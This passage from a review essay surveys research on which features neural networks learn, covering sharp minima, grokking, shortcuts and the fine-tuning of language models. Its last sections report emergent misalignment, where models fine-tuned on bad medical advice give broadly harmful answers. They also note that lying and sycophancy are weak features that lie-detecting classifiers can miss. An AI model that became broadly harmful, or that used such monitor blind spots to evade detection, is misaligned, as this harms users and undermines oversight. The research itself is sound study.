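where γ sets the weight of the wrong labels. For handwritten digits and house numbers, they used 512 training images and took the attack set from the rest of the original training data. For CIFAR-10, they used 10,000 training images and a network with about half a million weights. By varying γ and the size of the attack set, they obtained networks that fitted the correctly labelled images almost perfectly but differed widely in test accuracy, down to the level of guessing.

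The worse networks were in sharper minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. Wu and colleagues also trained networks normally from four kinds of random start, six times each. Average test accuracy was about 99% on the digits and between 79% and 85% on CIFAR-10. None of these starts led to solutions like those produced with the attack set.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, rewarded the network for any wrong answer on a second set of images. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, their loss is

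(1 − β) × average of −ln p on the training set + β × average of −ln(1 − p) on the poison set.

On house numbers, ResNet-18 reached 100% training accuracy with and without the second term, but its test accuracy was 28.2% with it and 97.1% without it. The network design, starting weights and other settings were identical. In a simpler task with two interleaved spirals, Huang and colleagues saved the network after every tenth pass of ordinary training and continued training each saved copy with the poisoned loss. Near every saved copy, they found a solution with almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training ended at 98.5% test accuracy.

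To explain why ordinary training avoids these solutions, they estimated the volume of the region around each one where the loss stays below 0.1. On house numbers, the regions around good solutions were larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. When a network has many weights, a small difference in width can produce a difference in volume this large. With 270,000 weights, a region 9% wider in every direction has about 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume.

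Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, extended the experiment to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Adding wrongly labelled images equal to only about 3% of the training set noticeably reduced the volumes, except in some CIFAR-10 runs. But they also found that a large volume doesn't guarantee good predictions. Networks trained on all 60,000 digits predict far better than networks trained on a 1% subset, yet they take up much less volume among the solutions that fit that subset. The volume estimates count only the region reachable in a straight line from the solution, and one unusually flat direction can dominate the result.

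Poisoned objectives show that bad solutions exist and that gradient descent can reach them. They don't show that gradient descent would reach them from the training set alone, because they also train the network on wrong labels for a second set of images from the same source as the test set. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is stronger evidence because its first stage uses no information about the true labels and its final stage uses only correct labels.

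### Less artificial starts

Large starting weights can lead a network to memorise its training data, even without any training on random labels. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) enlarged the random starting weights in the first layer of a two-layer network with a sine activation. As the weights grew, the network approached perfect training accuracy with test accuracy no better than chance. Peleg and Hein also found that large starting weights put SGD at a disadvantage.

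Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a network on half of the data until it fitted that half, then continued on all the data, as a company might when new data arrive. All the labels were correct. With SGD, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for one trained on all the data from the beginning. With Adam, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. Logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima to get stuck in, lost almost no accuracy.

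The network already fits the first half of the data when the second half arrives, so the new images produce much larger gradients than the old ones. Ash and Adams closed the gap by multiplying all the weights by a number such as 0.6 and adding a little noise before continuing. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident, so the old images contribute to the gradient again. Weight penalties did not close the gap for Ash and Adams, although they nearly did for Liu and colleagues. One possible reason is the learning rate, which was 0.001 for Ash and Adams but started at 0.1 for Liu and colleagues. Higher rates closed the gap in some of Ash and Adams's runs, but those networks had largely forgotten their first round of training and took about as long to train as new ones.

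Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, found that the learning-rate schedule can account for all the accuracy lost by training on a small set first. He trained ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and then on the full set, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% after each pass. After 100 passes on the small set, the rate had fallen to about 0.005, so the network could take only small steps when training on the full set began. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 at that point, the gap disappeared. In a similar test, *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not repair the bad start, because it raised accuracy by similar amounts in both networks: 10.9 points after a first round on 10% of the data and 10.1 points from a random start.

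Training first on completely random labels may even do less harm than training that produces partly useful features. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet18 on damaged versions of CIFAR-10, then on the clean data. They measured how useful the early features were by retraining only the last layer on clean data. The final network did only slightly worse when those features supported about 30% accuracy, but markedly worse when they supported about 60%. Igl and colleagues suggest that a network reuses old features if they are good enough to help and replaces them if they are useless.

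This seems to conflict with the 29-point loss from random labels that Liu and colleagues found, but Igl and colleagues used momentum and weight decay, which together removed nearly all of that loss. Momentum and weight decay therefore protect a network better from a useless start than from a mediocre one. When Igl and colleagues trained a new network on the damaged network's predictions for the training images, the new network reached normal test accuracy. Those predictions were fine, so the harm lay in the features the damaged network used to make them.

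Fresh data also change the outcome. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then on different CIFAR-10 images. The first stage could help or hurt depending on the settings, and it hurt when the later layers had become too specialised. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) proves that a simplified model still learns after training on a small set with random labels, provided it then gets unlimited new examples with real labels. Memorising old examples doesn't help with new ones, as in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues.

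Even ordinary random starts can lead to different solutions, as D'Amour and colleagues found. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in their random seeds and reached final losses within 5% of each other. They then trained each network on a new task that involved four cities at a time, all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. Median accuracy was 89% on new examples of that kind, but accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% on examples that mixed the two regions.

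To test whether the features from the first stage caused this spread, Yang and Park trained two of the poor networks to imitate the internal activity of a good one. This raised their accuracy on mixed examples to 27% and 28%, while imitating only the good network's outputs left it near 7%. The task is artificial and the networks are small, but the bad starts came just from the choice of random seed.

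## Can training push a network from noise or a shortcut to the true feature?

A network that has memorised its training examples makes almost no errors on them, so there is little left to push it towards the true feature. Training can prevent some of those errors from disappearing, change how many examples push the network towards each feature, or penalise the memorised solution more heavily.

### Flipping labels at random

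*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) again uses the model with one patch of signal and one patch of noise. The activation function is max(0, z)², so the network's response to each patch grows in proportion to its current size, and which response grows faster depends on n·SNR². With n = 1,000 examples, the two grow equally fast at an SNR of about 0.03. When the SNR is well below that, plain gradient descent can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, but the error on new data stays at or above 24%.

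The proposed remedy is to flip each training label with a small probability p, drawing new flips at every step so that the network cannot memorise them.

Early in training, the network's outputs are small and the flips make little difference. The signal and noise responses both grow, and the noise response becomes larger. The flips start to matter once the network fits its examples. Suppose it gives an example's original label a probability of 95%. An unflipped label then strengthens the memorised noise with a force of 0.05, while a flipped one weakens it with a force of 0.95. If 10% of labels flip, the average force is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.95 = −0.05, so the memorised noise shrinks. It grows again when the probability falls below 90%, so it ends up fluctuating around a constant level.

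The flips push the signal the wrong way just as often, so it is not obvious why the signal should keep growing. A rough calculation suggests that it grows because it fluctuates less than the noise responses do. A quantity that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 99% of where it began. Each example's noise response swings in this way, so it can hold its level only if the average push is slightly positive. The signal's update averages over all the examples, and nearly the same share of them are flipped at every step, so the signal hardly swings and the slight positive push makes it grow. Huang and colleagues prove that the noise parts stay bounded while the signal grows exponentially until it determines the network's answers. The error on new data is then at most 2exp(−Cd/n²), where C is a constant. This bound is close to zero if the number of dimensions d is well above n².

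They simulated this with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and 10% flips. Here n·SNR² is 1.6, near the threshold rather than far below it, but the noise responses start about eleven times as large as the signal response. Plain gradient descent drove the training loss to almost zero but predicted poorly. With flips, the training loss hovered around 0.5 while test accuracy kept improving over the 2,000 steps. They also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 photographs with noise added to the fine detail, and flips helped more as that noise increased.

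The method is slow when the signal is very faint, and the proof covers only a two-layer network with this activation. The method also does not protect against shortcuts, because many examples share them, just as they share the signal.

### Steps that overshoot

Large learning rates can have a similar effect. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model in which every example contains a true feature that is small in the input. Most examples also contain a much larger feature, such as a familiar background, that points to the right label. With a small learning rate, the network fits the data through the large feature, and its response to the small one stays close to where it started.

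With large steps, the output alternates between overshooting its target of 1 and falling short of it, and these errors do not cancel. In a version with one hidden unit and a step size slightly above the stable limit, the output alternates between 1.21 and 0.73, so it overshoots by 0.21 and falls short by 0.27. The overshoot is smaller because each update to the large feature's response is proportional to the error times the response itself. The response is larger during an overshoot, so a smaller error is enough to undo the previous step. Each pair of steps leaves a net upward error of 0.06, which increases the small feature's response. If that feature is a tenth as long as the large one, its response grows by about 0.06% per pair and doubles after about 1,100 pairs.

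Lu and colleagues prove that when a network trains on a single example without noise and its output always stays at least δ from the target, the small feature's contribution to the output eventually reaches δ. They also prove a version for many noisy examples. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached much higher test accuracy with a learning rate of 0.75 than with 0.01. This result fits the theory but does not show that weak features caused the gain.

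### Changing how many examples push each feature

People usually describe data augmentation as a way to get more data or to teach a network that, say, a mirrored cow is still a cow. Shen and colleagues argue that it also changes which features the network learns first. Suppose 950 of 1,000 photographs show an animal facing right and 50 show one facing left. As in the earlier example of side and rear views, the network memorises the 50. If we add a mirror image of every photograph, there are 1,000 of each view, and the network learns both before it memorises anything. In their model, the noise in an altered copy acts like new noise, so the network can't fit the copy by memorising the original.

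The alteration has to turn one view into the other. If 950 photographs are side views and 50 are taken from behind, mirroring doesn't help with the 50, because a mirrored side view is still a side view.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues weakened a spurious feature instead of strengthening a true one. They added a row of random values to one colour channel in some of the 32-by-32-pixel training photographs of cats and dogs, placing it in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The test photographs had no such row. In one version of the training, they randomly moved the row up or down by as much as two pixels in each pass through the data and changed nothing else.

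When the rows started at heights 12 and 19, or 9 and 22, shifting never put the two classes' rows at the same height, so the height still identified the class. Shifting nevertheless improved test accuracy. A likely reason is that each exact position now occurred in about a fifth as many pictures, which made the row harder to learn, although it was just as predictive. Random cropping, which also moves the animal, could improve accuracy further.

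Another test suggests that small shifts also help a network learn true features. A network trained on 25,000 photographs and one altered copy of each did nearly as well as one trained on 50,000 different photographs. One copy per photograph is hardly enough to teach a general rule about shifted images, so the copies probably helped in some other way.

The row experiment worked because the researchers knew which pixels were spurious. Cropping doesn't require that knowledge, but it leaves the green of a pasture in the image. Shen and colleagues suggest blurring images, which would remove the texture of grass, and changing their colours. But choosing those alterations requires deciding beforehand that the network should not learn texture or colour.

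### Freezing the weights on irrelevant inputs

Zhang and Liu restricted the network more directly, by stopping it from adapting to inputs they knew to be irrelevant. In their main task, four levels of evidence determine the label, from single ±1 factors up to a product of four factors. For half of the examples, the first three levels leave the two labels equally likely, and only the product of four factors determines which is correct. Each input has 3,124 numbers, of which 80 carry the evidence, 320 encode relations unrelated to the label, and 2,724 are noise.

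The table gives accuracy on the hardest half for three optimisers.

| Training | Test | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All inputs | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| Ordinary | Irrelevant inputs set to zero | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Weights on irrelevant inputs frozen | All inputs | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Irrelevant inputs set to zero | Irrelevant inputs set to zero | 83.1% | 79.7% | 72.8% |
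| Irrelevant inputs set to zero | All inputs | 77.1% | 70.5% | 70.9% |

In the third row, the irrelevant inputs still enter the network, but their weights are frozen at their random starting values, so training cannot tune them to coincidences in the sample. That alone raised accuracy by 18 to 20 points. Removing the same inputs after ordinary training had no effect, so they were not just adding noise to an otherwise good answer. Changing the optimiser did not help either, since all twenty configurations tried without freezing scored between 49.9% and 50.5%. Freezing only the weights for the unrelated relations, or only those for the plain noise, also did not help.

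Freezing also cut the number of adjustable weights from 800,514 to 21,250. Zhang and Liu did not compare this with freezing an equal number of other weights, so some of the gain may come from having fewer weights to adjust. They also chose the learning rate separately for each condition.

Removing a shortcut can work the same way. In another of their tasks, the label is the majority vote of 17 true features, and one stronger cue agrees with it about 90% of the time in training but only half the time in testing. Ordinary training reached 62% to 68% test accuracy. When the cue was removed from training, all three optimisers reached about 80%, so the network could learn the true features when no easier cue was available.

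The treatment largely failed on one task, which combined four levels of evidence with shortcuts and both kinds of irrelevant input. When Zhang and Liu removed everything except the evidence in both training and testing, overall accuracy rose by two to four points, but accuracy on the hardest examples was still only 51% to 52%. Those examples made up a quarter of the data instead of half, and their evidence was fainter relative to the measurement noise. The experiment does not separate these two causes, but it shows that a network can fail to learn a true feature even without shortcuts or irrelevant inputs.

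### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, matters most after the network has fitted its data. The 2025 paper *The Geometry of Grokking* illustrates this with a two-weight model that learns addition from one example. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the example is 1 + 1 = 2. Weights of 2 and 0 fit the example perfectly but give 6 for 3 + 5. The squares of those weights sum to 4. Weights of 1 and 1 also fit the example, and their squares sum to only 2. Weight decay slowly moves the model along the line of perfect fits to 1 and 1, where it can add any two numbers. In the experiment, the training loss was very low after about ten steps, but the model took a few hundred steps to predict new sums well.

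The penalty pushes the network toward the true rule here because that rule happens to have the smallest weights. If the true rule had been "twice the first number", the same penalty would have pushed the network away from it.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, apply this idea to grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and predicting new data well. They mainly train a small transformer on addition modulo 113, showing it some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They distinguish circuits, or internal mechanisms, that memorise the training pairs from circuits that compute the sum. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights.

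They argue that grokking needs a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first. Once the general circuit starts to form, shifting weight to it lowers the penalty without lowering confidence, so the memorising circuit fades. A simulation with two hand-built circuits behaved this way. The general circuit never took over when the researchers made it less efficient than the memorising one, and the delay disappeared when they made it as quick to learn.

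Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. The memorising circuit has to store each extra example, while the general circuit already handles it. Below some critical size, memorising should therefore need smaller weights, much as a lookup table is the shortest description of a very small dataset. Varma and colleagues checked this by training networks on random labels, which they can only memorise. To reach the same confidence, these networks needed larger weights when the training set was larger, while networks that computed the sum needed weights of the same size for every training set.

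### Sending a network back to memorising

The account predicts that a network that has learned the general rule will lose it if training continues on a small enough subset of the same data, even though every remaining example is correct and the network already gets them all right.

Varma and colleagues found this reversal and called it ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training on subsets of different sizes. The networks kept near-perfect accuracy on the left-out pairs when the subset was above the critical size, but accuracy dropped sharply to almost zero for subsets below it. The strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on the subset size at which the drop occurred. The theory had also predicted this, because stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more without changing which one it penalizes less.

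Close to the critical size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with a partial, delayed rise in test accuracy, in one case to 83%. This is weaker evidence because the theory allows this result but doesn't require it, and because the researchers suspect that many of those runs would have generalised fully if trained for longer.

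### Later tests of the account

Stronger weight decay should speed up the switch to the true feature. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports how long a network took to generalise when it learned modular addition and multiplication together.

| Weight decay | Steps until addition generalised |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 |
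| 0 | Never, within the training budget |

Too much weight decay stops a network from learning at all. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), 20% of a very small network's runs generalised without weight decay, 90% did at a strength of 0.1, and none did at 1.0. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every run with decay of up to 0.003 generalised, but at 0.01 the networks could not even fit their training set. The useful range differs between set-ups by a factor of a hundred or more.

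The 20% that generalised without decay are a problem for the account, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that others had seen such cases. They suggest that gradient descent alone also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, prove that plain gradient descent can produce the delay in a different way. Their data form four clusters labelled by an XOR rule, and a small share of the training labels are wrong. After one step, the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but does no better than chance on new data. A few steps later, it predicts new data almost perfectly and still fits the wrong labels.

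In the setting of the proof, which involves no penalty, the steps are so small that the network is barely more than 50% confident when it first gets every label right. The errors that determine the gradient are still almost as large as at the start, so all the examples keep pushing the network towards the features they share. Training accuracy can therefore reach 100% long before training has settled which features the network relies on.

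*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes the reverse change, in which networks that had learned the general rule without weight decay lost it after about 10⁷ steps on the original training set. The efficiency account predicts that networks lose the rule only when they train with weight decay and the dataset shrinks, so it doesn't explain this result.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether the weights must shrink before a network can generalise. They rescaled the weights after every step to hold their total length fixed. The networks generalised at every length tried, but fixing the length 10% above its usual value at the switch to generalising roughly doubled the waiting time. Smaller weights therefore speed up the switch but aren't necessary for it. This fits the efficiency account better than it may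 seem to, because at any fixed length the more efficient circuit still gives more confident answers and a lower loss. The effect changed when the network included layer normalisation, which makes its outputs depend less on the size of the weights.

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) claim to refute explanations based on weight decay. They trained a network on only 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 107, and it failed to generalise in 30,000 iterations, with or without decay. When they also trained it to match the output probabilities of a network that had already mastered addition modulo 113, it generalised without decay, while its weights grew. But those probabilities carry information about the general rule, so the result doesn't show what the network would have learned from the 20% alone. The 20%, about 2,290 pairs, may not have been below the critical size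 as Varma and colleagues define it. They put the critical size for a similar task below 1,500 pairs. They also followed some runs for millions of passes through the data, and a network with little data may fail to generalise only because training stops too early.

### When the shortcut is cheaper

The solution with the smaller weights can also be a shortcut. In the earlier example, the weights for a shortcut with 100 memorised exceptions had a squared length of 0.08, compared with 1 for the true feature, so weight decay would favour the shortcut.

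More data can reverse this if the shortcut has exceptions. Each exception adds 4/10,000 to the squared length, so with 10% exceptions, fitting n examples requires a squared length of about 0.04 + 0.00004n. That reaches 1 at 24,000 examples, and probably sooner, because so many memorised examples would begin to interfere with each other. This is a critical dataset size, as in grokking. A shortcut without exceptions has no critical size, because its squared length doesn't grow with more data.

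### Giving the exceptions more weight

If the exceptions decide the matter, one can make them count for more. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for very wide networks that shows how. Let α be the share of training examples on which the shortcut points to the right label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and the true feature. The network learns the shortcut faster at first if

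β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

If α is 95%, the shortcut leads unless the true feature is at least 90% as strong. If α is 50%, the left side is zero and the shortcut gets no head start, however strong it is. Weighting the minority group more heavily has the same effect on the early updates as collecting more examples from it.

The advantage may not last. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large enough model memorises the minority examples however heavily they are weighted, so reweighting works only if the model cannot memorise them or training stops before it does. Discarding part of the majority avoids this problem but leaves less data to train on. Both methods require knowing which group each training example belongs to.

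### Features that the network has learned but does not use

A network that follows a shortcut may still have learned the true feature. The last layer only combines the features that earlier layers compute, so if retraining that layer alone makes the network reliable on minority examples, the earlier layers must already have contained information about the true feature. Zhang and Liu cite work by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson in which retraining the last layer had this effect on networks trained on data with spurious correlations.

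Suppose the earlier layers detect the background and the animal's shape. The background agrees with the label in 95% of the training photographs, and the shape agrees in 85% of both the majority and the minority. If their errors are independent, the best last layer weights each by its log-odds, which is 2.94 for the background and 1.73 for the shape. The network therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, and gets every cow on a beach wrong. If we then retrain only the last layer on photographs in which half the cows and half the camels stand on grass and the rest on sand, the background's weight drops to zero. Accuracy on the minority rises from 0% to 85%. Accuracy on photographs from the original source falls from 95% to 85%, because the background was a useful predictor there.

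Retraining needs fewer group labels than reweighting the whole training set, since only the photographs used for retraining need their backgrounds recorded. The network should not have seen these photographs before, because it may classify a familiar cow on a beach correctly only because its earlier layers memorised it. Retraining can't recover a feature that the earlier layers never learned, and gradient starvation and memorised exceptions can keep them from learning it.

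Fazla and Hashemi try to do without group labels. They recorded a network's outputs during training on Waterbirds and found that it learned the backgrounds much earlier than the birds. To exploit this order, they first train a network with extra weight on the examples it already fits well, which strengthens its reliance on the background. They then freeze this network and add the logarithm of its predicted probabilities to the output of a second network during the second network's training. This uses gradient starvation deliberately: the second network has little left to learn from examples where the background already gives the answer, so it learns mostly from the others.

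The two networks separately score how hard each photograph's background and bird are to learn, and the researchers use these scores to choose a training set. Ordinary training on the chosen 10% of Waterbirds gave accuracy on the worst group 11.33 points higher than ordinary training on the full dataset.

The method replaces group labels with the assumption that whatever the network learns first is the shortcut. If the true feature were easier to learn, the method would treat it as the shortcut and train the second network to use something else.

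## Which feature does a language model follow when its fine-tuning data are ambiguous?

Most networks in the earlier experiments started from small random weights, so they had to build their features while they learned the task. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller set of examples for one task. After pretraining, the model already represents grammar, tone, topic and much else, so fine-tuning mostly selects among existing features.

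*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) gives two reasons for this view. The language model it tested was already good at working out logical rules before fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning it was still near chance on some rules that people learn. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how readily the model used the concepts it already had, without adding the ones it lacked.

Fine-tuning can also change a network's features, with poor results. In Yang and Park's city experiments, most networks did well on new questions of the kind they were fine-tuned on, even if they failed on questions that mixed the two regions. When Yang and Park limited how fast fine-tuning could change the networks' internal representations of the cities, accuracy on the first kind of question ranged from 10% to 86%, because the networks with poor features had relied on changing them to fit the task.

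A model can also represent a feature without preferring it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between a million and a billion words. The versions with little pretraining already represented linguistic features but still strongly favoured surface ones.

### Easily extracted features win

BERT, an early language model, also failed to use information that it represented. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, it accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In its training data, 90% of the examples with such overlap were labeled "entailment". Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy.

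Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. One is how easily a classifier can extract each feature after pretraining, which they measured by description length, much as Marty and colleagues did later. The other is the share of training examples that are evidence against the shortcut because they contain it without the true feature.

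They first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the true feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples were exceptions to the shortcut. They also tested a true feature whose description was about a thousand times as long as the shortcut's: whether the first and last numbers matched. The network then kept making errors even when exceptions made up a large part of the data.

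The same pattern appeared in pretrained models that judged whether English sentences were grammatical. In one of the 20 datasets, the true feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. Changing "wound" to "wounds" keeps the shortcut but breaks the agreement, so the new sentence is an exception. For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of exceptions a model needed to become almost perfect. The easier the true feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer exceptions the model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the true feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned it without any exceptions.

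These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues note that they did not establish a causal link. Doing so would require making a feature easier to extract and then checking whether fine-tuned models use it more. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the account to models that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

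### One strength score per feature

The classifier that sorted Spanish code from English prose by language was one of 1,326 trained in a 2026 experiment. The experimenters chose 37 features of text, such as language, emotional tone, lying and the presence of a particular emoji, which gave 663 usable pairs. They trained two classifiers for each pair, for example one on Spanish code against English prose and one on English code against Spanish prose. A language model wrote most of the passages and another checked them. The main classifier was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights.

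In the first of those cases, every Spanish code passage has the label X and every English prose passage has the label Y. The test passages separate the two features:

| Test passage | Answer by language | Answer by code or prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish prose | X | Y |
| English code | Y | X |

The experimenters measured how strongly the classifier favoured a feature by the natural logarithm of the odds it gave to that feature's answer, called the log-odds. If the log-odds for the answer based on language are 8 on Spanish prose and 4 on English code, the average is 6, or odds of about 400 to 1 for language.

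They then gave each feature a single strength, so that

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts how much the model favors one over the other. If language has a strength of 7 and code a strength of 1, the model should favor language by 6. It should then favor a third feature with a strength of 3 over code by 2, and favor language over that third feature by 4.

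To test the scores, the experimenters fitted them on all pairs but one and predicted the winner of the pair left out. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with linear probes, which leave the language model unchanged. The features also came close to forming a single ranking. When feature A beat feature B and B beat C, A beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

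For probes, a short calculation shows where such a score could come from. Suppose that Spanish shifts the model's average activity by a list of numbers a and English by −a, while code shifts it by b and prose by −b. Spanish code then lies at a + b and English prose at −a − b, and a simple probe scores each passage along the direction a + b. Spanish prose lies at a − b, so its score is

(a + b)·(a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

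The probe follows whichever feature moves the activity further. If a has length 3 and b has length 2, the probe follows language, by a margin of 3² − 2² = 5. A feature's strength is therefore roughly its squared size in the model's activity, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues called availability in image networks.

Measured activity predicted the strengths well for probes but less well for fine-tuning. For example, a single planted word influenced fine-tuned models far more than its small effect on average activity would suggest. Activity at the last position before the answer predicted fine-tuning strength better, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the average over the passage.

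### Lying is a weak feature

The strongest features included language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits), both of which run through an entire passage. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and an AI's references to itself were among the weakest. In one test of emotional tone against lying, the classifier confidently labelled a flat, factual-sounding passage "not emotional", although every sentence in it was absurdly false. A lie detector trained on lies that also differ in tone from the truthful examples may therefore detect tone instead. Fine-tuning a model with 27 billion weights strengthened all these weak features, harmfulness most of all, but most of them remained among the weakest.

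These results are about shortcuts, because the two features would also agree in new passages of the same kind. Which feature counts as the shortcut depends on what the classifier is for.

Exceptions help a classifier learn the weaker feature, up to a point. The experimenters added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the other. The classifier followed the weaker feature in 69% of cases, but this failed systematically when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7. Most of the failures involved features such as lying. When the experimenters added fewer exceptions, the result depended on the number of exceptions, not their share of the data. The number-sequence experiments by Lovering and colleagues could not distinguish these two effects because the training set was always the same size.

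A single score doesn't capture every effect. A model trained to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to tell confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were roughly equal in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs used neither and gave the same answer to nearly every passage.

The experimenters also had doubts about their own work. An automated research system and a coding assistant did much of it, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The experimenters rated its rigour slightly below that of a halfway report from MATS, a research training programme. They thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, and gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The machine-written passages concerned them most. However, the ranking was similar in four other language models,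 with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

### Naming the feature in the prompt

A prompt can favour one feature even when the examples stay the same. In the main experiments, the prompt stated only that each passage belonged to category X or Y. In a further test, the prompt described one of the features, for example with an instruction to answer X if the text was full of specific figures and to ignore everything else.

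Naming a feature moved fine-tuned models towards it in the large majority of the 1,326 cases, usually even when they had been favouring a competing feature. Models followed some of the strongest features less when those features were named, perhaps because they already followed them almost all the time. The larger model moved towards the named feature even when that feature was lying.

The instruction hardly changed the probes' predictions, even though it came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The instruction seems to change which features the model uses to answer, not how it represents the passage. Similarly, rewriting the passages to make the weaker feature more extreme shifted the log-odds towards that feature by about 3.7 on average in fine-tuned models but by only 0.22 in probes.

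*Focus on This, Not That!* (2024) trains models to follow instructions about which features to use and which to ignore.

### Harmful advice in one field or in all

Fine-tuning data can be just as ambiguous when a model learns how to behave instead of how to label examples. A model trained on harmful medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine or to be harmful in general, since both rules fit every example. Researchers call the second outcome emergent misalignment. Betley and others first reported it in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code, and Turner, Soligo and others soon produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights.

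Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones. They tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still gave harmful answers to general questions when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Those answers disappeared when they cut the bad advice to a twelfth of the data, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

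What worked was a penalty on changed behaviour elsewhere. They minimised

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects,

where the KL divergence measures how much the model's word probabilities have changed and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no harmful answers to the general test questions. With a smaller penalty, a model could also appear narrow, but general harm emerged when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. The general rule was present in such a model but too faint to affect its answers.

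### Which solution is more efficient and more stable?

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms. The simplest was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations at one layer. The other two were low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable additions to the weights.

To measure efficiency, they scaled each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change, and its loss was still lower when they scaled each solution to its own best size.

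To measure stability, they mixed noise into the learned change x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is random noise perpendicular to x, and ε sets the amount. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of the original change remains. The training loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level and in all three forms.

Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow rule and continued training them on the bad medical advice without the penalty. The models became harmful in general. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that a later paper by Soligo and others reached similar conclusions, and that a little training without the penalty was enough to bring general harm back.

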